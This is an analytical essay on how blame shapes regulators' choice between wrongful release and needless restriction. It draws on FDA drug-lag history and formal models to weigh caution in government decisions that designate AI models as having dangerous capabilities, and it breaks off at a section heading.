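# Visible and invisible errors: regulator blame and the case for or against caution in AI capability decisions

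## Two kinds of regulatory error and who sees them

A regulator who decides whether a product may reach the public can make two kinds of mistakes. One is approving a product that turns out to hurt people, and the other is holding back a product that would have helped them. Since the 1970s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, have argued that its officials fear approving a harmful drug much more than delaying a useful one. Reporters can find the patients a bad drug injured, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who died because they couldn't get a good one. The critics conclude that the agency is too cautious, and opponents of government review of AI models now make the same argument about officials who test those models for dangerous abilities.

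A case from the early 1980s shows this worry unusually clearly. An FDA team was reviewing recombinant human insulin, the first drug made by gene splicing. Henry Miller, who led the team, recalled in an essay for the Hoover Institution that it was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence of safety and effectiveness was compelling but still would not sign. If something went wrong, he told Miller, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Neither man could know whether the drug had a rare side effect. The supervisor then went on vacation, and Miller persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign. (*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay on a website critical of the agency, retells the story without that ending.) Because this is Miller's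 own account of an argument he won, it is better evidence that regulators fear blame than that this fear usually decides the outcome.

Suppose an official has to classify a new AI model that has solved enough hacking exercises in testing to land close to the line at which the government would call it dangerous. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gives American officials similar choices. Criminals might use the model to break into a hospital's network through a weakness in its security, but the hospital's engineers might use it to find and repair that weakness first. The official can learn something from the exercises about what the model can do, but very little about which group will get further with it, and she has to decide before anybody knows.

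### Definitions

*Wrongful release* means allowing the release of a product that does more harm than good. *Needless restriction* means refusing, delaying or limiting a product that would have done more good than harm. Both definitions depend on outcomes, so an official can weigh the evidence well and still commit a wrongful release through bad luck. They also depend on the net effect, so releasing a drug that kills a few patients but saves many more is not a wrongful release, even though the families of those who died may feel otherwise.

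The 1976 swine flu vaccine shows how much the reputation of a regulatory decision can differ from its total harms and benefits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* puts the toll at 532 cases of paralysis from Guillain-Barré syndrome, 32 of them fatal. The vaccine worked against the virus, but the epidemic never came, so there was little benefit to set against the paralysis. Had the epidemic arrived, the same vaccine might have counted as a success. Miller calls the approval a classic error, then corrects himself to say that people perceived it as one, "which is much the same thing." That is probably true for the career of the official who signed the approval, but not for the public, and the distinction matters when judging whether officials are too cautious or merely unpopular.

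*Blame asymmetry* means that Congress, the press and the public hold officials more accountable for a wrongful release than for an equally harmful needless restriction. The definition compares equally harmful errors because heavier blame for wrongful releases may be fair if they do more damage on average.

Most writers on drug regulation use statistical labels instead, calling wrongful release a Type I error and needless restriction a Type II error. In statistics, a Type I error is a false alarm, the rejection of a starting assumption that was true. A drug regulator starts by assuming that a new drug is unsafe or useless, so approving a bad one wrongly rejects that assumption. Capability testers, by contrast, are looking for a danger, so a positive result means they found one and a false negative means they missed one that exists. A drug regulator's Type I error therefore corresponds to a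 capability test's false negative, and a Type II error to a false positive.

The drug literature uses "type I" and "type II" inconsistently. The economist Walter Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, calls rejecting a good drug a type I error and approving a dangerous one a type II error. *Drug Evaluations* keeps the usual order, in which approving an unsafe drug is a type I error, but it also counts approving a merely ineffective drug as type I.

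### Four outcomes and their witnesses

Release and restriction can each turn out well or badly, which gives four outcomes. These outcomes differ a good deal in who can notice them.

| Outcome | Who can see it: drugs | Who can see it: AI models | Can anyone name the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after release | Patients and doctors, then reporters and Congress | Victims of misuse, and investigators if they can link the harm to a model | Usually |
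| Benefit after release | Patients who recover, their doctors, the maker | Users and the developer | Often, though a patient may not know that the drug made the difference |
| Benefit lost to restriction | The maker, and researchers who compare countries | The developer, and customers who wanted access | No |
| Harm averted by restriction | Researchers, if another country released the drug | Testers, who can describe a danger but not the attack that never happened | No |

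*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* has a smaller table of the same kind and gives the example of an invented boy called Tommy. If a new drug kills Tommy, television crews interview his parents. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug. The essay adds that wrongful release corrects itself, because injuries lead to complaints, penalties and medical review, whereas a needless refusal prompts no such response. The claim about self-correction seems right when someone traces the injury to its cause in time to act on it.

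But the essay calls the refusal of a harmful drug simply a "correct decision" and doesn't discuss it further. The people saved by that refusal are as anonymous as the people killed by a needless one. A count of identifiable victims therefore leaves out most of the harm caution does and most of the harm it prevents, and the invisibility of one group doesn't show which group is larger.

Visibility also depends on institutions. From 1968 through 1971, British doctors voluntarily reported bad drug reactions at nearly ten times the American rate per head, according to Wardell and Lasagna in *Regulation and Drug Development*. Britain had more new drugs, which could explain some of the gap but hardly a factor of ten, so much of the American harm presumably went unrecorded. Lost benefits can become visible too. Miller concedes that AIDS patients organized, watched the FDA's reviews closely and forced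 it to hurry. Unlike most patients, they had a known diagnosis and could name a drug they were waiting for.

### Where the argument came from

American drug law developed in response to disasters. In 1937, a medicine that its makers had dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and in 1938 Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale. Under the new law, applications gained approval automatically unless the FDA rejected them within 180 days, though the agency could extend that period by asking for more information.

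The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Nearly all the victims were European. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug, and Pandolfi recounts in *The Invisible Graveyard* that President Kennedy later gave her a medal. Officials rarely get public credit for preventing harm, but Kelsey did because the European cases showed what she had prevented.

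Congress still unanimously passed a stricter drug law in 1962, which required makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. That requirement came out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959 over high prices and drugs of doubtful value, and the thalidomide disaster got it passed. Wardell and Lasagna complain that the new rules would not have prevented a thalidomide-type tragedy, which is somewhat overstated. Ascik (1978) points out in *The Drug Regulation Act* that the manufacturer had lawfully given thalidomide to some American doctors for experimental use, and that the 1962 law brought human testing under FDA review for the first time. But the critics have a point about the politics, because Congress tightened a law that had just kept the drug off the American market.

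The critics relied on measurements by William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester. "Drug lag" is the extra time a drug takes to reach patients in one country compared with another because of regulation. Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where medical standards were similar. Ascik reports his counts from 1973: of 82 drugs available in both countries, 43 had reached Britain first, 25 had reached the United States first, and 14 had reached both in the same year. Another 98 drugs were sold in only one of the two countries, 77 of them in Britain. In *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979), Wardell traced the lag to the aftermath of the 1962 law and said it had become obvious by the late 1960s. He may not have coined the phrase, but it was in use by 1973. Alexander Schmidt, who became FDA commissioner that year, recalled in a 1985 interview for the FDA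 that his predecessors had already been denying that any drug lag existed. He thought the denials were foolish and that the name itself did damage, because people assume that a thing with a name must exist.

Critics quote Schmidt more often for a remark about Congress. Williams dates it to 1974 and quotes Schmidt as being "unable to find a single instance" of a congressional committee investigating the FDA's failure to approve a new drug. The Competitive Enterprise Institute prints a longer, undated version that uses "we" instead of "I". In it, Schmidt adds that hearings criticizing approvals had been too frequent to count, and that the message to his staff could not be clearer. Neither source gives the occasion, so the exact wording is uncertain.

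The complaint does fit Schmidt's experience. He described Senator Edward Kennedy's hearings on drug approval as an ambush, and a colleague told an FDA interviewer that public critics in those years generally said the agency should be doing more to protect people.

The remark no longer holds as a general rule about Congress, though. In 1980 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sent a House subcommittee *FDA Drug Approval*, a report whose subtitle described a lengthy process that delayed important new drugs. Miller himself counts more than a hundred studies, inquiries and congressional hearings on the harm done by the FDA's system. The remark is still right in a narrower sense, because Congress has looked into average delay many times, but an average doesn't identify particular victims whose parents could testify, and a hearing about one patient who missed one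 drug is much harder to arrange.

The graveyard image came later. In *Quotations*, a compilation of economists' views on the FDA, Williams calls the victims of overcaution "invisible" in 1996, and the economist Sam Peltzman writes in 2005 of "counterfactual deaths" among people who never knew what they had missed. By December 2018, Williams was using "invisible graveyard" for people who died while a cure sat in the FDA's review process. He introduced it as an existing term, so the phrase predates his column, but it is unclear who coined it.

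### What an AI capability decision is

Decisions about AI models work somewhat differently from FDA drug approvals. Testers first give the model tasks that stand in for something dangerous, such as finding a flaw in software and writing code to exploit it, and record how well it does. They compare the result with a threshold, the level of performance above which the model counts as dangerous. A *designation* is the official finding that a model has a dangerous capability. It may lead to further review, extra safeguards or limits on who can use the model, so a needless restriction can be anything from a few weeks' delay to a permanent refusal.

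Testing errors and decision errors are easy to confuse. Testers might correctly find that a model can break into networks, but restricting it could still be needless if defenders would have gained more from it than attackers. Testers might also miss the capability without the release doing any harm, because nobody with bad intentions discovers it either. A false positive makes needless restriction more likely, and a false negative makes wrongful release more likely, but a better test would not determine how much danger is worth accepting for how much benefit. Even with a flawless test, a threshold set too low can lead to *over-designation*, which means designating more models than a fair weighing of harms and benefits would justify.

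The default also differs. Since 1962, an American drug has stayed off the market until its maker proves it safe and effective. Where restriction depends on a designation, an AI model can be released if nobody designates it. This is closer to the 1938 drug law, under which a drug could be sold unless officials objected. An official who puts off a hard decision would therefore delay a drug's release but allow a model's.

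### Three claims to keep apart

The critics' case combines three claims that could be true or false separately. One is that officials are biased, meaning they restrict more than someone who gave equal weight to equal harms would. Slowness alone does not establish this, because bad management can cause the same backlog as fear. The FDA's division for heart drugs approved almost nothing for years. Schmidt, a cardiologist, admitted that there was a lag in the field but did not attribute it to caution. Wardell, a critic of the agency, blamed part of the delay on individual reviewers and noted that new management had helped.

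The claim that the bias does more harm than good is separate from the claim that it exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* argues that faster approval might cause hundreds of extra deaths and prevent thousands, in which case the country would have too few wrongful releases. The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the actual numbers, which are disputed. Peltzman puts deaths from delay in the thousands a year; in 1978 Sidney Wolfe and Benjamin Gordon of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told a Senate subcommittee that this was a myth spread by the drug industry. *Quotations* lists 35 economists who favor looser approval and only three dissenting passages. That ratio is striking even allowing for the list having been drawn up by advocates of looser approval, but it counts opinions about policy rather than deaths. Officials' bias toward caution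 could also do little damage if companies eager to sell push just as hard the other way.

The remaining claim is that both of these hold for AI, which evidence about drugs alone cannot establish. A drug mostly injures the patient who takes it, while a model that helps a thief harms somebody who never chose to use it and may never learn that a model was involved. Wardell could measure the drug lag only because Britain had already allowed the drugs. A developer that holds back a model may do so everywhere at once, leaving no country with the model to use as a comparison.

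## Models of a regulator that fears blame

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of how blame affects an official's decisions. The simplest version shows why an official who is blamed mainly for visible harm would restrict too much.

### The release threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an AI model is dangerous. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and *H* the harm of releasing it if it is dangerous. Release brings an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B* and an expected harm of *pH*, while refusal brings neither. On average, then, society gains from release when

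*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the *release threshold*, the highest probability of danger at which a decision-maker still allows release. If, for illustration, *B* is 10 and *H* is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%.

Now suppose that the official cares only about blame. The public blames her by an amount *a* for each unit of harm after a release, and by an amount *b* for each unit of benefit lost to a refusal. She expects blame of *apH* if she releases the AI model and *b*(1 − *p*)*B* if she refuses it. She therefore releases it only when

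*p* < *bB* / (*bB* + *aH*).

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, so that a lost benefit brings a fifth as much blame as an equal harm, her threshold is 2/92, or about 2.2%. She refuses every AI model whose probability of danger is between 2.2% and 10%, although releasing each of them would benefit society on average.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to release a hundred AI models, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous. If she released them all, about 95 would be safe and produce 950 units of benefit, while about five would be dangerous and cause 450 units of harm, for a net benefit of 500. But her expected blame is 4.5 for each release and 1.9 for each refusal, so she refuses all hundred. About 95 of those refusals are needless, but nobody can tell which ones.

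Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters here. If the public became ten times angrier about both errors, the threshold would not move. An official who is terrified of blame for both errors can therefore decide exactly as society would want. Even mild pressure can bias an official badly if it all comes from one side. A ratio of five has the same effect as believing that every harm is five times its true size.

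The formula assumes that a regulator cares only about blame, but most officials presumably care about the public too. Suppose she gives each unit of public gain or loss the same weight as one unit of blame. Each unit of harm then counts as 2, each unit of benefit counts as 1.2, and her threshold rises to 12/192, or 6.25%, which narrows the gap with society's threshold but doesn't close it. The formula also assumes that blame rises in proportion to harm without limit, which is doubtful for a catastrophe. The bias matters only for AI models whose probability of danger lies between the two thresholds. If the evidence usually put that probability below 1% or above 50%, she and society would nearly always agree.

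The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) apply the same idea to drugs in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*. A drug's benefits raise a patient's chance of survival, and its side effects lower it. Someone who counts a death from the drug as *w* times as bad as a death the drug would have prevented accepts the drug only if the gain is at least *w* times the loss. At a weight of 1.5, a drug that kills 10% of patients has to save 15%. Their *w* corresponds to *a*/*b*, which is 5 with the numbers above, so the same drug would have to save 50%. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favor a weight of 1, which maximizes the patient's chance of survival.

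Viscusi and Zeckhauser also suspect that the FDA does something cruder than giving safety a high weight. In their simplified account, the agency sets separate limits for safety and effectiveness, so a drug that breaches the safety limit fails however many lives it would save. They contrast this with a decision Zeckhauser and his wife made when she had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors disliked a bone marrow transplant because the treatment itself killed about 4% of patients. When pressed, they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by about 10 percentage points. The couple went ahead and she recovered, but the odds would have justified the choice even if she hadn't. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that outsiders can't readily observe how the FDA weighs safety against effectiveness, so the separate limits are their interpretation of its practice and not a documented rule.

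### Firms that know more than the regulator

The threshold formula takes applications for approval as given. In practice, the maker decides whether and when to apply, and it usually knows more about the product than the regulator does. The political scientists Carpenter and Ting (2007) model the consequences in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*.

In the model, a firm has a product that is either promising or weak, and only the firm knows which. The firm can run up to two public tests, each of which succeeds or fails, before it applies for approval or gives up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm. A promising product meets her standard after one success, but a weak product needs two.

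The regulator's decision is hard when a firm applies after a single success. If she approved every such application, firms with weak products would all apply immediately, but if she refused every one, she would turn away promising products too. So when weak products are common enough to worry her, she refuses just often enough that a firm with a weak product gains nothing by applying early instead of testing again. She therefore approves some weak products and refuses some promising ones, even though she reasons correctly from what she knows. She would make neither kind of error if she knew what the firm knew.

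The pattern of errors then depends on the cost of testing, which is lower for large, experienced firms. After short testing, a small firm with a weak product is tempted to apply immediately because another test is expensive. The regulator therefore trusts small firms' early applications less and refuses them more often. As a result, wrongful refusals are more common among small firms, and bad approvals are more common among large ones. After long testing, the pattern reverses. A small firm that has paid for a second test after failing the first must think well of its product, so the regulator is readier to approve it. A large firm's second test is weak evidence of such confidence because it costs the firm little.

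In this model, a regulator that fears a safety disaster sets a higher standard, so it makes fewer bad approvals and more wrongful refusals, as expected. But even with the same regulator applying the same standard, a critic who studied only small companies refused after short trials would find plenty of overcaution, while one who studied large companies after equally short trials would find laxity.

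Carpenter and Ting tested part of this theory on FDA data. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious post-approval label revisions that the GAO had identified. For a larger set of 1,071 drugs, they checked whether any highly developed country had later withdrawn the drug. Among large firms whose drugs had gone through long testing, those with more experience made fewer apparent errors in both data sets, as the theory implies. The evidence for the opposite pattern after short testing is much weaker. That pattern was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs, and it nearly disappeared when they widened the group to 34.

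Measures of wrongful release such as new warnings are loose, because a drug that gains a warning may still do more good than harm. Carpenter and Ting did not test their predictions about wrongful refusals. Such refusals are hard to identify, because most drugs that succeed abroad eventually win American approval, and if every country wrongly refuses a drug, there is no record of what it would have done.

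### When complaints make officials lenient

A refused company notices the lost benefits, and it can afford lawyers and a press office. If its complaints are most of what the official hears, *b* could be larger than *a*, whereas the usual account makes *b* small because nobody notices lost benefits. Swapping the two weights, so that *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.2, raises the release threshold to 10/28, or about 36%. She would then release an AI model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, at an average loss to society of 20 units.

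*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) explains how this leniency could arise even in an official who wants to do a good job. In its example, an official regulates electricity prices. The company knows its true costs, but the official has only an estimate, which is more accurate if she is competent. She wants outsiders, such as future employers, to think she is competent. The company makes it known that it will publicize her mistakes when she is too tough and keep quiet when she is too generous.

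Able officials don't mind this, because their tough decisions usually turn out to be right. Less able officials know that their tough decisions more often turn out wrong and that nobody will check a generous one, so they are sometimes generous even when their estimates favor toughness. If they were always generous, outsiders would take any tough decision as proof of ability, which would give less able officials a reason to fake toughness. The bias toward generosity appears only once they care enough about their reputation, and it grows as they care more.

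The direction of officials' bias depends on which mistakes become public. If outsiders saw only the mistakes of being too generous, the same officials would be too tough, to avoid blame, which is roughly what critics say about the FDA. If outsiders saw every mistake, or none, Leaver finds no bias in either direction. Total secrecy would be a strange remedy, but the result shows that the bias comes from uneven exposure rather than from exposure itself.

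Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. A company asks for higher prices itself when its costs rise, but when costs fall, the commission has to open a review to lower them, which the company will resent. Leaver reasoned that commissioners with longer terms worry less about their reputation with their next employer, so they should open more of these reviews. If companies were bribing commissioners instead, longer terms should mean fewer reviews, because corrupt relationships take time to build.

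The data fit her account much better than bribery. When operating costs were lowest, a six-year term rather than a five-year one was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review, but term length made no difference when costs were highest. Households also paid about 0.07 cents less per kilowatt-hour for each extra year of the term. However, term length only indirectly measures how much a regulator worries about reputation. Setting electricity prices is also very different from judging whether a product could kill people, where a mistake in the company's favor is much harder to hide.

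Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, finds a similar pull toward leniency without any threat from a company. Agencies rely on complaints to discover mistakes, but people don't complain about mistakes in their favor. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) gives the example of guilty suspects, who have no reason to point out that a police officer should have arrested them. A complaint brings an investigation and possibly a penalty, so an official can protect herself by giving people what they ask for. Prendergast cites press reports that American tax audits fell sharply after Congress increased its oversight of the tax agency, because auditors feared for their jobs.

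An agency can make an official less afraid to say no by ignoring some justified complaints, investigating cases in which nobody complained, or delaying decisions until she is more certain. These measures also make the agency look slow and unresponsive, and it may correct fewer mistakes despite investigating more often.

In Prendergast's model, an agency slows down to help officials who fear refusing people, so slowness can have a cause other than bad management or the fear of approving drugs.

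An official who wrongly designates an AI model as dangerous can expect its developer to protest and cite its own tests. If she wrongly clears a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to correct her. Both Leaver's and Prendergast's reasoning therefore points toward too much leniency where refused developers complain the loudest. Victims of a wrongful release could complain just as loudly once they knew the cause. Patients injured by a drug may learn the cause more often than people harmed through an AI model, so similar incentives could produce caution in drug regulation and leniency in AI regulation.

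Exposing both kinds of mistake wouldn't necessarily make officials decide quickly. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) models a regulator who can't assign any probability to danger but knows that critics will judge her once the truth comes out. She chooses the option that minimizes the worst possible criticism, and she can approve a product partially, either in some markets only or after a delay.

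To apply Malladi's reasoning to the earlier numbers, suppose that critics punish both errors equally and that the regulator releases an AI model to a share *y* of the market. She risks blame of 90*y* if the model is dangerous and 10(1 − *y*) if it is safe. The most blame she could face is smallest when these are equal, which happens at a tenth of the market. With the lopsided weights of 1 and 0.2, the share drops to about 2%. She holds the product back even though she isn't waiting for new evidence. Malladi assumes that the truth emerges whatever the regulator decides, but it might not if an AI model stays unreleased everywhere.

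### Learning from an uncertain product

A regulator can also change her mind after seeing how a product performs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that when two products have the same expected risk, she should often prefer the one whose risk is more uncertain, because she can keep it if it turns out well and withdraw it if it doesn't. Most people would rather approve the one whose risk is well known.

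Their example is a patient who needs treatment twice, with each healthy outcome counting as 1. Doctors are certain that the old treatment works half the time. They know so little about the new treatment that every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely, so their best estimate is that it also works half the time.

Using the old treatment twice gives an expected total of 1. The new treatment starts with the same even chance. If it works, doctors have reason to think better of it, and the probability that it will work again rises to two-thirds, so the patient stays with it. If it fails, that probability drops to one-third, and the patient switches to the old treatment, which still offers one-half. The expected total is

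0.5 × (1 + 2/3) + 0.5 × (0 + 1/2) ≈ 1.08.

(Viscusi and Zeckhauser print 1.085, because they round two-thirds up to 0.67.)

The gain of 8% comes entirely from the chance to switch. A patient who had to stay with the new treatment after a failure would average 1, no better than with the old one. The gain also shrinks as knowledge grows. If doctors had already seen the new treatment succeed in 100 of 200 trials, one more success would raise their estimate from 50% to only 50.2%. The stakes are larger for a regulator than for one patient, because everyone who later needs the treatment benefits from what doctors learn from the early users. Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that the early users must themselves expect to benefit, so the argument doesn't justify sacrificing them for later patients.

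An official who fears blame has the opposite preference. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a drug with an expected side-effect risk of about 1%. There is a one-in-ten chance that the true risk will prove to be 5% or 10%, in which case the regulator withdraws the drug. Otherwise, it will prove to be 1% or less. Patients do better with this drug than with one whose risk is certain to stay at 1%, but the official does worse because she has a one-in-ten chance of having to withdraw a drug she approved.

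They offer two pieces of evidence that people in positions of responsibility think this way. Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two versions of a dye for medical scans. The old version was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but some scientists put the risk at zero and others as high as one in 50,000. Although the new version was safer on the best estimate, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected less legal liability. This is a fairly clear sign of aversion to uncertain risks, but 43% chose the new version. The judges were also thinking about lawsuits against a company rather than criticism of an agency.

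The other evidence comes from FDA officials whom Viscusi and Zeckhauser trained in decision analysis in the early 1980s. Asked why they didn't want to rely on their own best estimates of uncertain risks, the officials most often answered that they didn't want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. Viscusi and Zeckhauser recalled this some thirty years later and gave no count of the answers. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that officials felt pressure from *a*, though it doesn't show how much they felt from *b*.

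The learning argument depends on harm being reversible. Withdrawal has to stop the damage before it outweighs what the regulator has learned, and it can't undo deaths. In a second example from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, failure means death and the uncertain treatment still comes out ahead, by 1.17 to 1. But this works because a patient who dies in the first round can't die again in the second, so it wouldn't hold for a product that harms new people in each round. An AI model also can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded its files.

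Regulators also have to be willing to withdraw products, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser doubt that they always are. They point to Avandia, a diabetes drug that stayed on the American market after Europe removed it amid reports linking it to heart attacks. Agencies dislike admitting errors, and patients who already take a drug may want to keep it. This reluctance to withdraw drugs weakens their argument somewhat, since a trial is worth less if the regulator won't act on a bad result. They also say an agency that withdraws hardly any of the drugs it approved is almost certainly too strict. By their figures, makers or regulators withdrew 16 of the 548 new drugs approved from 1975 to 1999, or about 3%. They don't say what rate would be right, so it is hard to know whether 3% counts as hardly any.

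### What decisions reveal about blame

In these models, an official restricts too much if the weight *a* is larger than the weight *b*, and too little if *b* is larger. The weights have to come from outside the models, and inferring them from what officials do is harder than it looks.

Suppose researchers learned that an official releases AI models up to a 2.2% probability of danger and refuses them above that. If they were sure that *B* was 10 and *H* was 90, they could conclude that she weighs harm five times as heavily as lost benefit. But an official who weighs the two equally and believes that *H* is 450 would use the same threshold. Critics would call both officials overcautious, and they would be wrong about the second if she was right about the harm. Since people who disagree about AI regulation mostly disagree about the size of *H*, researchers could not tell from an official's decisions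 alone whether she was biased. Even with agreed values for *B* and *H*, they could infer only the ratio of *a* to *b* from her threshold, not the size of either.

A lopsided error record doesn't by itself show that an official fears blame. Suppose a hundred AI models each have a 20% chance of being dangerous, and releasing them all would bring 800 units of benefit and 1,800 of harm. A fair official would refuse them all, making about 80 needless restrictions and no wrongful releases. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) sensibly treat lopsided errors as a clue that an organization with a secret decision-making algorithm may be serving its own interests. They would require the organization to explain itself or disclose more, and it could still rebut the suspicion. An official with 80 needless restrictions should likewise have to explain her estimates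 of harm and benefit.

The weights can also change. Malladi contrasts Milton Friedman's 1973 view that regulators worry only about mistaken approvals with Carpenter's 2004 argument that patient groups had made wrongful refusals much more visible. If Carpenter is right, *b* rose at the FDA between those dates, and an estimate from the 1970s would overstate the agency's bias today. Laboratory experiments can test whether people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act, but the weights for a particular official also depend on who is watching her and what they can see.

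## What the record of drug approval shows

Since the early 1970s, critics of the FDA have tested its caution by comparing its decisions with those made in another country or under an older US law.

### America and Britain

Wardell compared Britain and the United States on the assumption that they had regulated drugs similarly until Congress passed the 1962 law. If so, a gap that opened afterwards would mostly reflect that law. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, Wardell (1973) found the gap widest among heart, stomach and lung drugs, diuretics, and antibacterial drugs.

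More drugs aren't necessarily better, so Wardell also had to show that the missing ones were worth having. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, by the political scientist David Seidman, Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs and usually concluded that Americans should have had them. British doctors told him that the drugs were important, while most American doctors hadn't heard of them. He then weighed the side effects in Britain against the benefits and judged that the extra harm was small. These checks are reasonable, though doctors may overrate drugs they are used to prescribing, and Wardell made the medical judgments himself.

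At first the FDA denied that Americans were missing anything. In 1973 Henry Simmons, who ran its drug bureau, told a Senate subcommittee that he knew of no important foreign drug that was "known to be safe and effective" and had no good American alternative. Seidman points out that this was nearly circular, because the FDA counted a drug as known to be safe and effective only if the evidence met the FDA's own standard. In 1974 another head of the bureau, Richard Crout, retracted the agency's earlier statements. Commissioner Schmidt conceded the lag, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*, but denied that patients had gone without any significant breakthrough.

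The worst case was heart drugs, where the FDA approved nothing new between 1968 and 1972. FDA staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block approvals in that field, and that he distrusted the companies and thought doctors already had enough drugs. By 1974, Wardell himself testified that the agency had improved markedly. The episode is good evidence that the FDA was too slow, but it gives little support to the blame theory, since the official seems to have acted on his opinion of the drug industry rather than fear of Congress.

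*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 through 1987, found that new drugs reached the United States an average of 1.9 years after Britain in both the earlier and the later part of that period. Britain got a new drug first 114 times and the United States 41 times. But the numbers of drugs sold in only one of the two countries had become much closer, with 70 sold only in Britain and 54 only in the United States. For the years up to March 1979, the Cato Institute's *Rx* had still reported a ratio of three or four to one in nine areas of medicine. The studies cover somewhat different drugs, but together they suggest that by the 1980s Americans were more often waiting for a drug than going without it.

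*The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of this literature, reports that most studies found long delays in Sweden and Norway as well as the United States, and the shortest delays in Britain and West Germany. Norwegian officials could refuse a drug simply because they saw no medical need for another one. Hostile hearings in Congress can't explain the Scandinavian delays, so they may not explain all of the American delay.

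### Before and after the 1962 law

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the rate at which new drugs were introduced in the United States across two periods. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 through 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 through 1970.

To estimate how many would have appeared without the new law, Peltzman assumed that companies decide how many drugs they want on the market by looking at how many prescriptions patients fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year the companies close part of the gap between that number and the number they have already developed:

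new drugs = *k* × (drugs wanted − drugs already developed).

Peltzman estimated from data for 1948 through 1962 that *k* was about 0.67, meaning that companies closed two-thirds of the gap in a year. With the later figures for prescriptions and spending, the formula predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

The FDA correctly objected that the decline had begun before the law passed. New drugs peaked at 63 in 1959 and had fallen to 27 just before passage. Peltzman's formula reproduces that fall, which counts in its favor, though fifteen years of data can't test a formula very rigorously. Cruder comparisons depend heavily on their starting point. Dale Gieringer's 1985 article for the Cato Institute reports a drop from 50 new drugs a year to 17, but its starting period, 1955 through 1960, includes the peak.

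Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas raise a more serious objection in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman's formula covers only the demand for drugs, and he attributed everything it couldn't explain to regulation. But companies might have used up the easier discoveries during the 1950s, and advances in toxicology might have made testing more expensive even without a legal requirement. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that even if the whole FDA staff "had gone fishing," companies would have tested fewer risky drugs after 1962.

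Britain offers a partial check, because its companies worked with the same science and had seen thalidomide's effects at first hand. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. American introductions therefore fell by 54% relative to Britain's, whereas Peltzman's formula implies a fall of 66% for the later years. This suggests that something specific to the United States caused most, but not all, of the decline. Peltzman thinks the comparison understates the law's effect, because British companies also gave up on drugs they couldn't sell to Americans. Grabowski and his colleagues made a fuller comparison with Britain and also concluded that regulation explained a large part of the decline, but not all of it.

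The lost drugs matter only if they would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing worthless drugs before 1962, sales would have dropped as doctors learned that the drugs didn't work. He compared sales one year and four years after launch and found almost no drop. He estimated that patients wasted about $0.4 million on a year's new drugs in the first year after launch and gained $43 million from them. He put the net loss from the law at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

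Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the 1973 hearings, attacked this reasoning. Peltzman told him that if a drug were an advance, somebody ought to be buying it. Nelson then cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Nelson had the stronger argument, because many patients recover anyway, so neither they nor their doctors can easily tell whether a drug helped. A drug may keep selling because they mistakenly believe it works.

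Peltzman checked his answer against expert opinion by counting every drug whose effectiveness the American Medical Association's evaluations described as unproven or doubtful. He found 8 among 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 and 2 among 94 introduced in 1964–70. He discounted the difference partly because his test fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. He also estimated that wasted spending was about a third of the drugs' value to consumers in both periods. Still, a drop from 10% to about 2% is roughly what supporters of the law would have hoped for, and it fits poorly with his conclusion that Congress might as well have imposed an arbitrary quota on new drugs.

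None of these figures measures lives saved or lost, because the 1973 paper leaves out drug safety. Peltzman addressed safety in a longer study, which weighed the harm from occasional drugs like thalidomide against the harm from delaying major advances. According to Seidman, Peltzman concluded that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance, but that Americans would probably be better off accepting more risk to get new drugs sooner.

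### Counting the deaths

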